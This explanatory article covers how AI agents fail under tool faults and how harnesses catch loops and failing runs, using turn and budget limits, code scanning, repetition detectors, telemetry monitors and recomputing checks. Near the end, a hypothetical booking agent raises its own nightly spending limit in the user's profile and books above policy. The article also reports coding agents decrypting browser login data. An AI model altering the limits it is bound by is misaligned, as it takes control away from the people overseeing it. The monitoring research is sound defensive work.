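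The two models also performed similarly on these tasks when there were no faults. On completed fault-free runs, the larger one scored 8.37 and the smaller one 8.13, so the test compared different model sizes but not very different levels of skill. Under faults, the larger model failed to finish 20 of its 225 runs and the smaller one 10. All but two of the larger model's unfinished runs hit a time limit, which may have been because it ran more slowly on the researchers' consumer hardware.

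Zhu and colleagues compared a wider range of sizes and found an advantage for larger models. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with gains of 4.9 percentage points in recovery from faults and 17.9 points in success without faults. The models came from four developers and differ in more than size, so this trend is also uncertain. Together, the two studies suggest that fault tolerance improves more slowly with size than general ability does, but neither isolates the effect of size in the largest proprietary models.

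The choice of framework may also matter. Agents built with the LangChain framework lost less of their score than agents in the other two, though the statistical evidence is weak. One of the others exposed its agents to far more faults, 8.6 per run compared with 2.3 for LangChain, which may explain its lower score.

### Stopping early or finishing the task

An agent can fail by giving up too soon or by carrying on too long. All of Tian and colleagues' tasks had a solution, so stopping was always a mistake. But early abandonment accounted for only 27% of the failed runs. In 49%, the agent kept calling tools intensively without recovering.

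Some of Zhu and colleagues' tasks were impossible because a necessary tool was permanently broken and had no substitute. The correct response was to stop and report the problem. Under the standard prompt, the nine models did this in only 1% to 9% of runs. That prompt told them to complete every part of the task and didn't mention stopping, which may explain much of the result. When the warning prompt told them to stop and explain if a step was impossible, the rate for Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, rose from 1% to 27%. A developer who wants an agent to stop safely should therefore say in its instructions that stopping is acceptable.

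An agent should be less persistent when a mistake would do more harm. Let *p* be the chance that continuing leads to a correct result, *V* the value of that result, and *C* the loss from a wrong one, both compared with stopping now. Continuing is worthwhile if *pV* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*V* + *C*). If a correct booking is worth 50 dollars to the user and a wrong one costs 150, the agent should continue only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. For another price search, *C* is close to zero, so even a small chance of success justifies the attempt. An agent that accepts corrupted data will overestimate *p*, which is a reason for the harness to set the limits on actions that could cause large losses.

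Stopping after an irreversible action causes its own problems, so a good plan puts the uncertain steps first. Trofimov and Novikov recommend tools that offer a price quote or a temporary hold before the purchase. With quotes for both the flight and the hotel, the agent with the 1,500-euro budget would have seen that the total was 1,600 euros and could have stopped before buying anything.

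## How are endless loops prevented and caught?

In many agents, the model decides when a run ends, so a looping agent continues until something outside the model stops it. The simplest safeguard is a hard numerical limit that the developer sets before the run and the harness enforces.

### Hard limits

A hard limit works without any judgement about what the agent is doing. Each kind of limit caps one quantity, so a loop that uses little of it can run for a long time.

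| Limit | What it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Passes through the agent's loop | A single turn that hangs or makes many tool calls |
| Tool calls | Uses of the tools, sometimes separately for each tool | Loops in which the model writes text but calls no tool |
| Recursion depth | Nested calls or, in some frameworks, steps through a workflow | Loops inside a single step |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | Hung tools, and harmful actions that take few tokens |
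| Money | Spending on the model | Purchases and other costs outside the model |
| Wall-clock time | Duration of the run | Fast loops that do a lot before the time runs out |

In one *Vending-Bench* run, o3-mini wrote about 1,300 messages without calling a tool, so a limit on tool calls would not have stopped it. A limit on turns would have, but stopping a tool call that never returns takes a timer, because the turn count stops rising.

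Anthropic's agent toolkit defines a turn as one pass through the loop, in which the model writes output and the harness runs any tool calls in it. If the developer sets no limit, the run continues until the model stops calling tools. The final text reply also counts as a turn, so a task that needs three turns of tool calls needs a limit of at least four. If a message the user sent during the run is still waiting when the run reaches its turn limit, the toolkit starts a new turn count for that message. The spending total carries over, so a budget limits a long conversation better than a turn limit does.

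The toolkit's budget includes spending by subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts. But the harness can calculate the cost of a model response only after it arrives, so spending can exceed the cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever the subagents spend before they stop. The toolkit calculates spending from tokens and doesn't count purchases, so a cap of 5 dollars would not stop the Lisbon agent from buying a second flight.

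LangGraph is a framework in which a developer lays out an agent's workflow as a graph of connected nodes. Its "recursion limit" caps the number of steps a run can take through the graph. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, a help page for developers who hit the limit, gives the example of a loop in which node A leads to node B and B leads back to A. A complex graph can also reach the default limit without looping, and the page suggests raising the limit in that case, to 1,000 for example, though a limit that high gives little protection against a loop.

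Reaching a limit can also throw away useful work. OpenAI's toolkit raises an error at the turn limit, but according to *Running agents*, the developer can supply a function that returns a controlled final answer instead, such as a message that the agent couldn't finish. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes how LangGraph can give a workflow a count of its remaining steps, so that the workflow can return what it has before the error occurs.

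### What a loop costs

Late turns cost more than early ones, because the harness usually resends the whole history with every model call. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The model reads 2,000 tokens on turn 1, 4,000 on turn 2, and so on, so over *n* turns it reads

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) tokens.

In this example, 50 turns use about 2.55 million input tokens and 100 turns use about 10.1 million. At an illustrative price of 3 dollars per million tokens, that costs 7.65 dollars for 50 turns and 30.30 dollars for 100. Ending a loop at turn 50 instead of turn 100 saves about three quarters of the input cost.

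Prompt caching, a discount on text the model has recently processed, reduces these amounts. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the full price, the 100 turns cost about $3.57. Doubling the number of turns still more than triples the total.

Many harnesses also compact the history by replacing older messages with a summary when the context is nearly full. This limits how many tokens the model processes each turn but can make loops more likely. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 300 tasks that require many tool calls. They counted a run as looping if the agent repeated an earlier call and got the same result. With the full history, 29.0% of runs looped, compared with 57.3% when the harness summarised any history longer than 4,096 tokens.

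A second test suggests that the model repeats calls after a compaction because it has lost the record of its latest call. At 300 points that followed a compaction, Chen and colleagues sampled the model's next action with and without that record. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Most current agents can hold far more than 4,096 tokens before they need a summary, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

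### Finding loops before release

Developers can also analyse an agent's code, without running it, to look for loops that no limit covers. *When Agents Do Not Stop*, a preprint from July 2026, presents IAL-Scan, a tool for this. The preprint defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. A feedback path is a route through the program along which the result of one such action can lead to another. IAL-Scan does not count an exit from that path as a limit if the model's output alone decides whether the program takes it.

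These paths are hard to find because frameworks often hide them. In the LangGraph example, the developer declares one connection from A to B and another from B to A, so no line of code looks like a loop. IAL-Scan therefore starts by translating the project into a common format that records its model calls, tool calls, changes to stored data, exits and limits. It adds connections that the code doesn't state directly, using built-in descriptions of how eight frameworks pass control between components.

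It then builds a graph from these records and finds cycles by searching for groups of nodes that can all reach one another. It keeps a cycle only if the agent can reach it from its starting point and the cycle contains a costly action or makes stored data grow. For each remaining cycle, it identifies what controls whether the loop continues, such as a fixed counter, the model's output or a tool error, and checks whether a limit covers the path. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, filters out cycles that look harmless.

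The check for coverage matters because a limit on one loop doesn't limit another loop around it. Suppose a second agent reviews the Lisbon bookings and makes the first agent try again whenever it finds a mistake. Each attempt has a limit of 20 turns, but nothing limits the number of attempts. If the reviewer never approves the result, the run never ends, even though every attempt stays within its limit.

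The preprint's main example comes from bisheng, an open-source platform for building AI applications. Its code for calling models from the company Moonshot contains a loop that continues while the model's reply includes a tool call. When the reply includes a web search call, the code adds two messages to the history and calls the model again. The code's `break` command ends only an inner loop that goes through the tool calls in one reply. The outer loop has no timeout or call limit, so it runs for as long as the model keeps producing search calls. The loop is also inside the function that the rest of the program uses to call the model, so an outside turn counter would probably count the whole loop as one model call.

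The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public Python projects. It found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The most common were unlimited retries (17), unlimited repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents without a turn limit (14). In one of NVIDIA's example applications, the code responds to an empty reply by adding "Respond with a real output" to the history and calling the model again, with no limit on how often. The six false reports were loops that did have limits, but the limits were hard to find in the code, such as a framework default of three iterations.

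Of IAL-Scan's 74 reports, 68 were correct, a precision of 91.9%. Reviewers counted a report as correct if they found an uncovered path in the code; they did not observe the agents looping forever.

IAL-Scan's recall, the share of all real failures that it finds, can't be measured because there is no independent list of the failures in these projects. The researchers reviewed 239 places that only a coding agent or a direct GPT-5.5 analysis had flagged and found seven more failures, so recall is at most 68 out of 75, or 91%, for the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had a candidate. Nobody checked the other 6,285 projects with a second method. The filtering also varies between runs, and two repeat runs on the same code found only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures.

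Code analysis also can't detect an agent that repeats itself without exceeding its limits, so the preprint excludes runs that merely make no progress. Only a check during the run can catch those.

### Detecting repetition during a run

The basic check computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from each tool call's name and arguments. Identical calls get identical hashes, so the harness can detect repeats quickly. Before hashing, the harness should put the arguments into a standard order and remove irrelevant differences such as extra spaces.

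Published rules differ in how many repeated calls they allow. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts three identical calls in a row as a loop, and found at least one loop in 12.4% of one model's samples. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that sends the model a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight that fail in the same way. Requesting the next page of a file resets that count because the call's arguments are different.

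Adding the tool's result to the fingerprint avoids some false alarms. A coding agent may run the same test after each change, and a new result means it has learned something. Even an exact repeat with the same result is only weak evidence that a run will fail. In Chen and colleagues' tests with compacted histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. A watchdog that ended each run at its first repeat would also have stopped the 52% of looping runs that succeeded.

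Counting identical calls in a row misses longer cycles. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark of defects in coding agents, treats an alternating pattern such as A, B, A, B as a separate defect from a repeated step. A sliding-window detector catches both by counting how often each fingerprint occurs among the most recent steps:

```
WINDOW = 12      # number of recent steps to remember
LIMIT  = 3       # number of matches that counts as a loop
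recent = empty list

after each step:
    key = hash(tool name, tidied arguments, tidied result)
    add key to the end of recent
    if recent has more than WINDOW keys:
        remove the oldest key
    if key occurs at least LIMIT times in recent:
        report a loop
```

If the Lisbon agent repeats the same hotel search, this detector reports a loop on the third search. If the agent alternates between a hotel search and a map lookup, the detector reports a loop on the fifth step. With these settings, it can catch cycles of up to five steps. A larger window catches longer cycles but is also more likely to flag an agent that repeats a call for a good reason.

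The harness can also check whether the agent's surroundings return to an earlier state. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, tested this with Jev, a fast model that picks actions from a list without writing out its reasoning. In one simulated household task, Jev examined a closed microwave, opened it, closed it and examined it again. When Jev proposed to examine the microwave a third time in the same state, the harness intercepted the action and let a language model choose the next two. Jev then finished the task at step 34, whereas without this help it reached the 100-step limit.

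The state description must leave out anything that changes even when the agent is looping, so Yu and colleagues excluded the step number and the growing history. For the *Vending-Bench* agent that waited day after day without selling anything, the harness would also have to ignore the date. This approach suits simulated worlds that list their state in text. On a live website, advertisements and session codes may change with every visit, so someone has to decide which changes matter.

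Once a loop is detected, the agent still needs to know what to do next. On 134 household tasks, Jev alone succeeded 77.6% of the time. When Yu and colleagues replaced each repeated action with Jev's next choice, the rate rose to 88.8%, and when a language model stepped in, it averaged 98.6% across seven models. Chen and colleagues only blocked repeats, which reduced the share of looping runs from 57.3% to 46.7% but hardly changed their agent's success rate (25.1% to 25.3%).

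### A slow job that looks like a loop

Suppose the Lisbon hotel confirms bookings by hand, which takes an hour. The agent checks the status every few minutes and gets the reply "pending" each time. The tool, arguments and result are the same, so the sliding-window detector reports a loop on the third check, even though the agent is right to keep checking. Including the result in the fingerprint would help only if the reply showed progress, such as a changing queue position.

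One remedy is to allow more repeated calls for status checks. PraisonAI, an agent framework, has a guard that warns, then blocks the call, then ends the run as calls to a tool accumulate. By default, these steps happen at 5, 8 and 12 calls for tools that are safe to repeat, and at 3, 5 and 7 for tools that change something. For an agent that monitors a slow job, the documentation suggests raising the limits for safe-to-repeat tools to 15, 25 and 40. The guard classifies unfamiliar tools partly by name and treats those with "check" in their names as safe to repeat. A payment tool named "checkout" could therefore get the higher limits, so developers should classify important tools themselves.

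The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* would handle the hotel example better. Because the status checks succeed, it would send the agent a reminder without ending the run. But if the hotel never answered, the agent would keep checking until it used up its overall step budget.

A better solution is for the agent to make one call to a tool that returns when the status changes or a set time passes, while ordinary software does the polling. Waiting then takes one step instead of dozens, and the model doesn't reread its history at every check. Someone still has to choose the time limit, which is difficult when nobody knows how long the job should take.

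### Reworded searches that look like progress

Suppose the agent searches the web for "Lisbon hotels under 80 dollars", then "cheap rooms in Lisbon below $80", then "budget accommodation Lisbon", and so on. Each search has a new fingerprint, so the detector never reports a loop.

A similarity check can catch an agent that keeps repeating nearly the same action. It converts the text of each action into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close two embeddings are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests treating an agent as probably stuck when the similarity of consecutive actions exceeds 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. But the check could wrongly flag an agent that searches for "hotels in Lisbon on 11 March" and then, after correcting the arrival date, for "hotels in Lisbon on 12 March".

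*Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to detect unproductive cycles, using 1,575 runs of a stock market agent, 57 of which contained such cycles. The first method looked for similar outputs, the second looked for repeated sequences of operations, and the third used output similarity to confirm a repeated sequence.

| Method | Share of unproductive cycles caught | Share of flagged runs that were really unproductive |
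|---|---|---|
| Similar outputs | 91% | 16% |
| Repeated sequences | 88% | 30% |
| Both | 86% | 62% |

Similarity alone also flagged 267 healthy runs, about 18% of them, mainly because price histories of different companies had very similar embeddings, so an agent comparing two companies appeared to be repeating itself. The combination flagged about 30 healthy runs, or 2%, as calculated from the reported rates. George and colleagues chose the best thresholds on the same runs they tested on, so errors would probably be more common in a new application.

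Another approach ignores the wording and counts calls to the same tool. PraisonAI's guard does this, and with its default settings it would stop the Lisbon agent's searches at the twelfth call in a turn. It would also stop a research task that needed 15 different searches.

Counting new information separates these cases better. The harness can keep a list of the hotels that the searches have returned and report a loop after, say, five searches that add none. This rule does not depend on how the agent words its searches, and it does not flag the productive research task, but the developer has to write a different rule for each kind of task.

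Where no such rule is available, a detector that needs little compute can pass uncertain cases to a language model. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) does this for coding agents. When a simple rule flags a possible loop, a model reads a digest of the agent's last 24 actions, with instructions to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress. The digest includes search patterns and error types but omits the task itself, so the model can recognise reworded searches but can't check whether they are relevant to the user's request.

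## Can a watchdog spot a failing run from its measurements alone?

A loop detector looks for a pattern that its developer expected. A more general method is to record healthy runs, learn what their measurements usually look like, and raise an alarm when a new run's measurements differ. The developer then doesn't need to list possible failures or have a second language model read every step. But this method can detect only failures that change the measurements, and several common failures don't.

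### From telemetry to surprise

Telemetry is the set of measurements that a harness can take from each step, such as how long it took and whether it returned an error. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) represents each step as 43 numbers. Thirty-two are a crude fingerprint of the step's text, computed from its three-character sequences. Four summarise how improbable the model's words were, based on the probabilities the model gave them. The rest record the type of action, the time it took, the length of the output and any error.

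The monitor predicts each step's measurements from the steps before it. Dubey trains the predictor, an echo-state network, only on healthy runs. The network's internal connections are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a prediction. Training takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a fully trained recurrent network.

The monitor measures how surprising a step is by dividing each prediction error by its usual size in healthy runs, squaring the results and taking the largest. It averages this value over several networks and rescales it to a score *z*, which is around 0 for ordinary steps and higher for more unusual ones. If the Lisbon agent's hotel searches normally take two seconds and return a page of text, a search that takes 20 seconds and returns one line gets a high score.

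### Adding up small surprises

The simplest alarm rule is a limit on a single step, such as *z* above 3. It catches large jumps but misses a run that is slightly odd at every step. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations instead:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *z*(*t*) − *k*), with *S*(0) = 0.

The allowance *k* is the amount of surprise subtracted at each step. On ordinary steps, *z* is usually below *k*, so *S* falls, and the maximum keeps it from going below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*.

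Suppose *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 4, and a fault raises *z* from 0 to 1.5 for the rest of the run.

| Step after the fault | *z* | Calculation | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the fifth shifted step, although no step comes near the single-step limit of 3. A single spike of *z* = 3 adds only 2.5 to the sum, and five ordinary steps bring it back to zero.

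A constant shift of *z* triggers the alarm at the first step *n* for which *n*(*z* − *k*) > *h*. A shift of 0.6 therefore takes 41 steps to trigger it, and a shift of 0.5 or less never does. Real scores fluctuate, so delays vary, but the run can easily end before a weak enough shift triggers the alarm.

SAS, a maker of statistical software, describes choosing *k* and *h* by the average number of measurements before an alarm, which should be large while the process is healthy and small after a shift. This suits a factory line that runs for months. An agent's run may last only a few dozen steps, so Dubey counts false alarms per run. The monitor scores healthy runs that it did not train on and records the highest sum each one reaches. For a target false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the level that 95% of those runs stay below.

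A CUSUM can also start above zero. JMP, another statistics program, offers this "head start" because it speeds up detection of a fault present from the beginning and has little effect on a healthy process. In the example, starting at 2 would bring the alarm forward to the third step. But four ordinary steps would use up the head start, so it helps only against faults in the first few steps.

Dubey keeps separate sums for the text, the word probabilities and the actions, and compares the highest of the three with the threshold. Otherwise, a shift in only the four probability measures could disappear in an average over all 43 numbers. In tests on simulated telemetry, keeping separate sums mattered more than the choice of predictor. A conventional recurrent network with the same separate sums outperformed the echo-state network.

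### What the monitor caught

Dubey's collection contains 2,823 runs by agents built on Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small or older models. Dubey writes in the preprint's introduction that 770 of the runs used real tools, but in a later section that all of them did. In many of the runs, Dubey injected a fault at a recorded step. The detection rate depended heavily on the kind of fault and varied widely among nine sets of runs.

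| Injected fault | Share of faulty runs detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% in seven of the nine sets |
| A sudden change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of the five sets that had it |
| Garbled tool data | 5% to 50% |
| The wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The monitor was much better at detecting changes in what the agent did than in what it read. Dubey therefore added nine measurements of the content of tool results, such as whether a result resembles the query and whether its data format is valid. With a separate alarm for these measurements, detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58% across 313 runs. When a single limit on false alarms covered both the old and new measurements, detection rose only to 45%.

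Removing the word probabilities had almost no effect on the results in four sets of runs. The method should therefore also work with model providers that don't reveal these probabilities, as long as the harness records tool results in a structured form.

Slow accumulation helps most when many steps follow the fault. Dubey compared the echo-state monitor with a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a step lies from typical healthy steps, allowing for measurements that usually vary together. This simpler method has no memory of earlier steps and needs about a fiftieth of the computation. Across 1,002 runs with injected faults, the echo-state monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps followed the fault, 14 points higher with four to eight steps, and 40 points higher with nine or more. On two sets of short runs, a version of the simpler method performed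 better overall.

Many failing runs end before a monitor can accumulate enough evidence to flag them. Dubey also tested the monitor on 1,882 usable runs from AFTraj-2K, a dataset that another group built. A failed run scored higher than a healthy one about 75% of the time, but with false alarms limited to 5%, the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the decisive error. Only 7% had nine or more steps left after the error, and the monitor caught 51% of those, compared with 17% for the Mahalanobis distance. The usefulness of an accumulating monitor therefore depends on how many steps typically follow an error.

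### Failures that nobody injected

Injected faults begin abruptly and come from a list the tester wrote, so they may be easier to detect than natural ones. To test this, Dubey collected 30 runs without injected faults, using a high temperature setting to make the model's output more random. Eleven failed. Seven were silent aborts, three contained invented counts, and one mixed in material that its sources did not support.

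The monitors caught one of the three invented counts. They ranked the failures no better than chance, and some scored failed runs lower than healthy ones more often than not. This is probably partly because a run that stops early has fewer steps in which its score can rise. Dubey had also calibrated the monitors under conditions that didn't match the high temperature used here, so the test can't show how much that difference contributed to the poor results. Eleven failures are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the results give no reason to assume that the rates for injected faults also apply to failures that weren't injected.

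A five-line program that checks whether the final step is empty or contains only a tool call did better on the silent aborts. It caught all seven without flagging a healthy run. Dubey then planned a larger study of invented results and decided in advance that it would need at least ten cases. The study's 55 runs produced two, so Dubey drew no conclusion about detection.

### Checks that recompute the answer

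The five-line program is a deterministic check, a fixed rule that needs no training and no threshold. Dubey wrote three more:

- a totals check, which recalculates the run's stated total from the tool results that the agent received
- a coverage check, which confirms that the agent made every call the task requires
- a contract check, which tests whether each tool result has one of the shapes that the tool can return

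Dubey compared the totals and coverage checks with the monitor on the same runs.

| Runs | Caught by totals check | Caught with coverage added | Healthy runs the checks flagged | Caught by monitor | Healthy runs the monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 60% | 96% | 0 of 63 | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| High temperature | 65% | 96% | 0 of 38 | 40% | 6 of 38 (16%) |

Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures in the low-temperature runs, which gave them an advantage there. The results barely changed in a fairer test on 120 later runs with new tasks. The unchanged checks caught 54% of failures, or 93% with coverage added, and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. With only 64 healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

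The contract check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of runs with corrupted context and 44% of looping runs, but none of the other injected faults. Its alarms almost always came within one step of the fault, because it tests each result as it arrives instead of waiting for the final answer.

These checks work because a program can test the structure of the tasks. The correct total can be calculated from the tool results, the developer can list the necessary calls in advance, and each tool has a known output format. Nearly every failure was a wrong total or a missing call, so the checks tested almost the same thing as the grading.

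For the Lisbon trip, a harness could add up the flight and hotel prices and confirm that both bookings exist. It couldn't determine which hotel the user would like best or whether a summary of the conference programme is good. A coverage check also relies on the developer having thought of every valid way to do the task. If the agent can get the price from either of two tools, a rule that requires one of them will flag healthy runs that use the other.

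Rules about how an agent works predict failure less well than rules about what it delivers. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes five rules of the first kind for agents that handle retail orders, such as a rule that the order's status must permit the requested change. In 359 runs, the rules flagged 19 of 94 failures and 21 of 265 successes. The researchers confirmed every violation in the original records, so the 21 successful runs did break a rule and still reached the right result.

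For example, in two runs a customer wanted to exchange a pair of boots and make a return, but preferred the exchange if only one was possible. One agent processed the return first, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. The other made the exchange first and then tried the return. Both agents broke the rule about order status, but only the first failed the customer. A watchdog that stopped both runs would enforce the shop's policy, which may be worth doing, but it would not be detecting failed tasks.

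### Learning from failed runs

A monitor can also learn what tends to come before failure from records of failed runs, if the developer has kept them. The easiest label to get is each run's final outcome, which many systems already record. PrefixGuard, a monitor by Huang and colleagues, uses only these labels.

PrefixGuard converts each step into a standard record of the action, tool, arguments, result and status, and sorts the records into 16 or 32 kinds of event. A small recurrent network then updates its estimate of the risk of failure after each event. A language model works out the record format before training, but the monitor doesn't call a language model during a run. The developer chooses whether the monitor estimates the risk of failure within a few steps or at any later point.

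Huang and colleagues tested this on four public benchmarks with runs from 39 models. They set the alarm threshold to flag about 10% of successful runs. These results are for monitors that predict failure at any later point in the run. The lead is the share of the run remaining at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Failed runs flagged before the end | Successful runs flagged | Average lead |
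|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 88% | 11% | 62% |

On τ²-Bench, a monitor that predicted only whether a run would fail within the next three steps flagged nearly every failed run, but its average lead was 17%.

On TerminalBench, PrefixGuard's first alarm came on average about 29% of the way through the failed runs it caught, which is early for evidence of a specific mistake. The monitor may partly have recognised hard tasks or weak agents, since every task in the test set also appeared in the training set, usually with many of the same models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured its performance on new tasks and agents.

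They also compared PrefixGuard with three older methods for finding anomalies in computer logs, which learn only from successful runs. One of these caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but with a lead of only 4% to 8%, when most of the money had already been spent. The lack of failure labels doesn't fully explain the late warnings, because a fourth method learned from outcomes and also warned late. All four received a much simpler description of each step than PrefixGuard did, so the detail in the records probably matters as much as the labels.

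A run's outcome is also a poor label for its early steps. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to rate how relevant each turn of a failed run was to the failure. Across five datasets, which included conversations as well as agent runs, only 5% to 11% of turns received a high rating. The first highly rated turn came, on average, 63% of the way through the run in one agent dataset and 69% in the other. If every step of a failed run is labelled "failing", most of the steps with that label could just as well have come from a successful run.

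Baidya and colleagues keep the outcome labels but train a second network to estimate how much each turn contributed to the outcome. They combine its estimates with those of a conventional predictor. A separate program decides when to raise the alarm, and the developer can make it favour earliness or accuracy without retraining. When earliness didn't count, the best accuracy was 79% on AppWorld, where agents use simulated phone apps and 60% of runs fail. It was 94% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks of which agents fail 33%. Accuracy gives missed failures and false alarms equal weight, which may not suit an agent that handles payments.

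The alternative is to label individual steps. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash mark the first critical error that the agent never corrected, and treated all earlier steps as healthy. On 150 runs that people also labelled, 80% of Gemini's marks were within one step of the human ones. The monitor applies a simple statistical formula to 31 measurements, including counts of repeated actions, loops and errors. It performed about as well as a method that uses the internal probabilities of the agent's model.

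This study used newer models than Dubey's, and its simple counts were less informative for the stronger models. On one benchmark, the counts ranked a failing moment above a healthy one 85% of the time for Qwen3-VL-30B, a mid-sized open model, but only 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 68% for GPT-5.2. Stronger models may fail in less visible ways, though other differences between the runs could explain the gap.

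*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) needs the fewest labels after Dubey's monitor. Advani trained it on 5,752 good action sequences. One part of the network learns whether a sequence fits the task. Another learns to reproduce good sequences, so a large reproduction error suggests that the sequence is malformed. To set the threshold, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good sequences, such as closing the music app during a search for new songs.

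On test sequences made in the same way, Trajectory Guard caught 91% of the bad ones, and 94% of its alarms were correct. Out-of-place steps like these are probably easier to detect than natural mistakes. Trajectory Guard also caught 86% and 92% of the bad runs in two outside collections, but neither contained any good runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. It performed worse on sequences of more than ten steps, where a watchdog is most useful.

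The results in this table come from different tasks and measures, so they don't rank the monitors.

| Monitor | Training data | Cost of a check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey | Healthy runs | Under 1 millisecond per step | 54% of failures caught, 17% of healthy runs flagged |
| Advani | Healthy sequences, plus synthetic errors to set the threshold | 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, 161 without one | 91% of synthetic errors caught, 94% of alarms correct |
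| Huang and colleagues | 4,233 to 24,077 runs per benchmark, labelled by outcome | No model call, and no increase as the run gets longer | 66% to 88% of failures caught, 9% to 11% of successful runs flagged |
| Baidya and colleagues | 3,150 and 9,594 agent runs, labelled by outcome | 36 to 112 milliseconds, under 0.003 cents | 79% and 94% accuracy |
| Pan and colleagues | Runs labelled by outcome and first uncorrected error | Simple counts, no model call | Failing moments ranked above healthy ones 68% to 85% of the time |

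A monitor trained on healthy runs, plus any deterministic checks the task allows, is the practical choice for a new agent with no record of failures. Outcome labels become useful once the developer has collected enough failures. The smallest training set in Baidya and colleagues' tests had 813 examples, which were conversations rather than agent runs.

### Failures that leave no trace

For example, the hotel tool returns a believable price of 80 dollars for a room that costs 180. The call takes the usual time, the reply has the usual length and format, and the agent responds as it would to any cheap room. The wrong price differs from the true one by no more than genuine prices differ from each other.

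A monitor that uses only a run's measurements can't distinguish a failing run from a healthy one with the same measurements. Its score at each step depends only on the measurements up to that step, so both runs get the same score, whatever formula the monitor uses. It will therefore catch such failures only as often as it raises false alarms on similar healthy runs. Dubey reaches the same conclusion about plausible wrong values, which only an outside reference can expose.

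Omissions can be just as hard to detect, because every step the agent does take may be normal, as when DeepSeek V4 Pro never opened the alarm rules.

Slow drift changes the measurements, but only a little at a time. The predictor bases each forecast on recent steps, so a run that gradually moves away from its task remains easy to predict, and *z* may never rise much above *k*. In Dubey's tests, every monitor that relied on surprise at each step missed slow drift. Comparing each step with the run as a whole detected it weakly.

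Dubey's monitor also caught problems with agents' actions more often than problems with content on an outside benchmark, ATBench, a collection of agent runs labelled safe or unsafe. On 604 runs from ATBench, it caught 51% of those in which an agent used more access than it should have, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information.

An invented number may leave no trace in the telemetry either, but it can be checked against the run's tool results. Dubey wrote a check that tries to trace every sum of money the agent mentions to a tool result, or to arithmetic on tool results. It caught six of eleven made-up inputs in runs designed to provoke invention, and flagged none of the nine healthy runs. It would not catch the Lisbon hotel's price, because the 80 dollars came from a tool.

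## When must a monitor read what the agent is doing?

Suppose the Lisbon agent can't find a room within the company's limit of 80 dollars a night. It reads the travel policy, opens the user's profile, raises the limit to 200 dollars, and books a room for 180. The agent has permission to make each of these calls, since it also saves seat preferences in the profile. Every call is quick and returns no error. But the agent has changed the limit it was supposed to obey, and nobody at the company would have approved that.

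These four tool calls look ordinary to a telemetry monitor, and a permission check that considers one call at a time allows them all. A monitor can find the problem only by reading what the agent changed and comparing it with what the user asked for.

A single action can also look worse than it is. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026) reports that the security company Sophos, in a week of data from June 2026, found coding agents setting off rules written to catch human intruders. One of those rules fires when a program decrypts the browser's saved login data, which an intruder does to steal passwords. In Sophos's example, a coding agent did it, almost certainly to operate the browser for its user. The rule can't distinguish these cases because the difference lies in the user's request.

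### Rules written in advance

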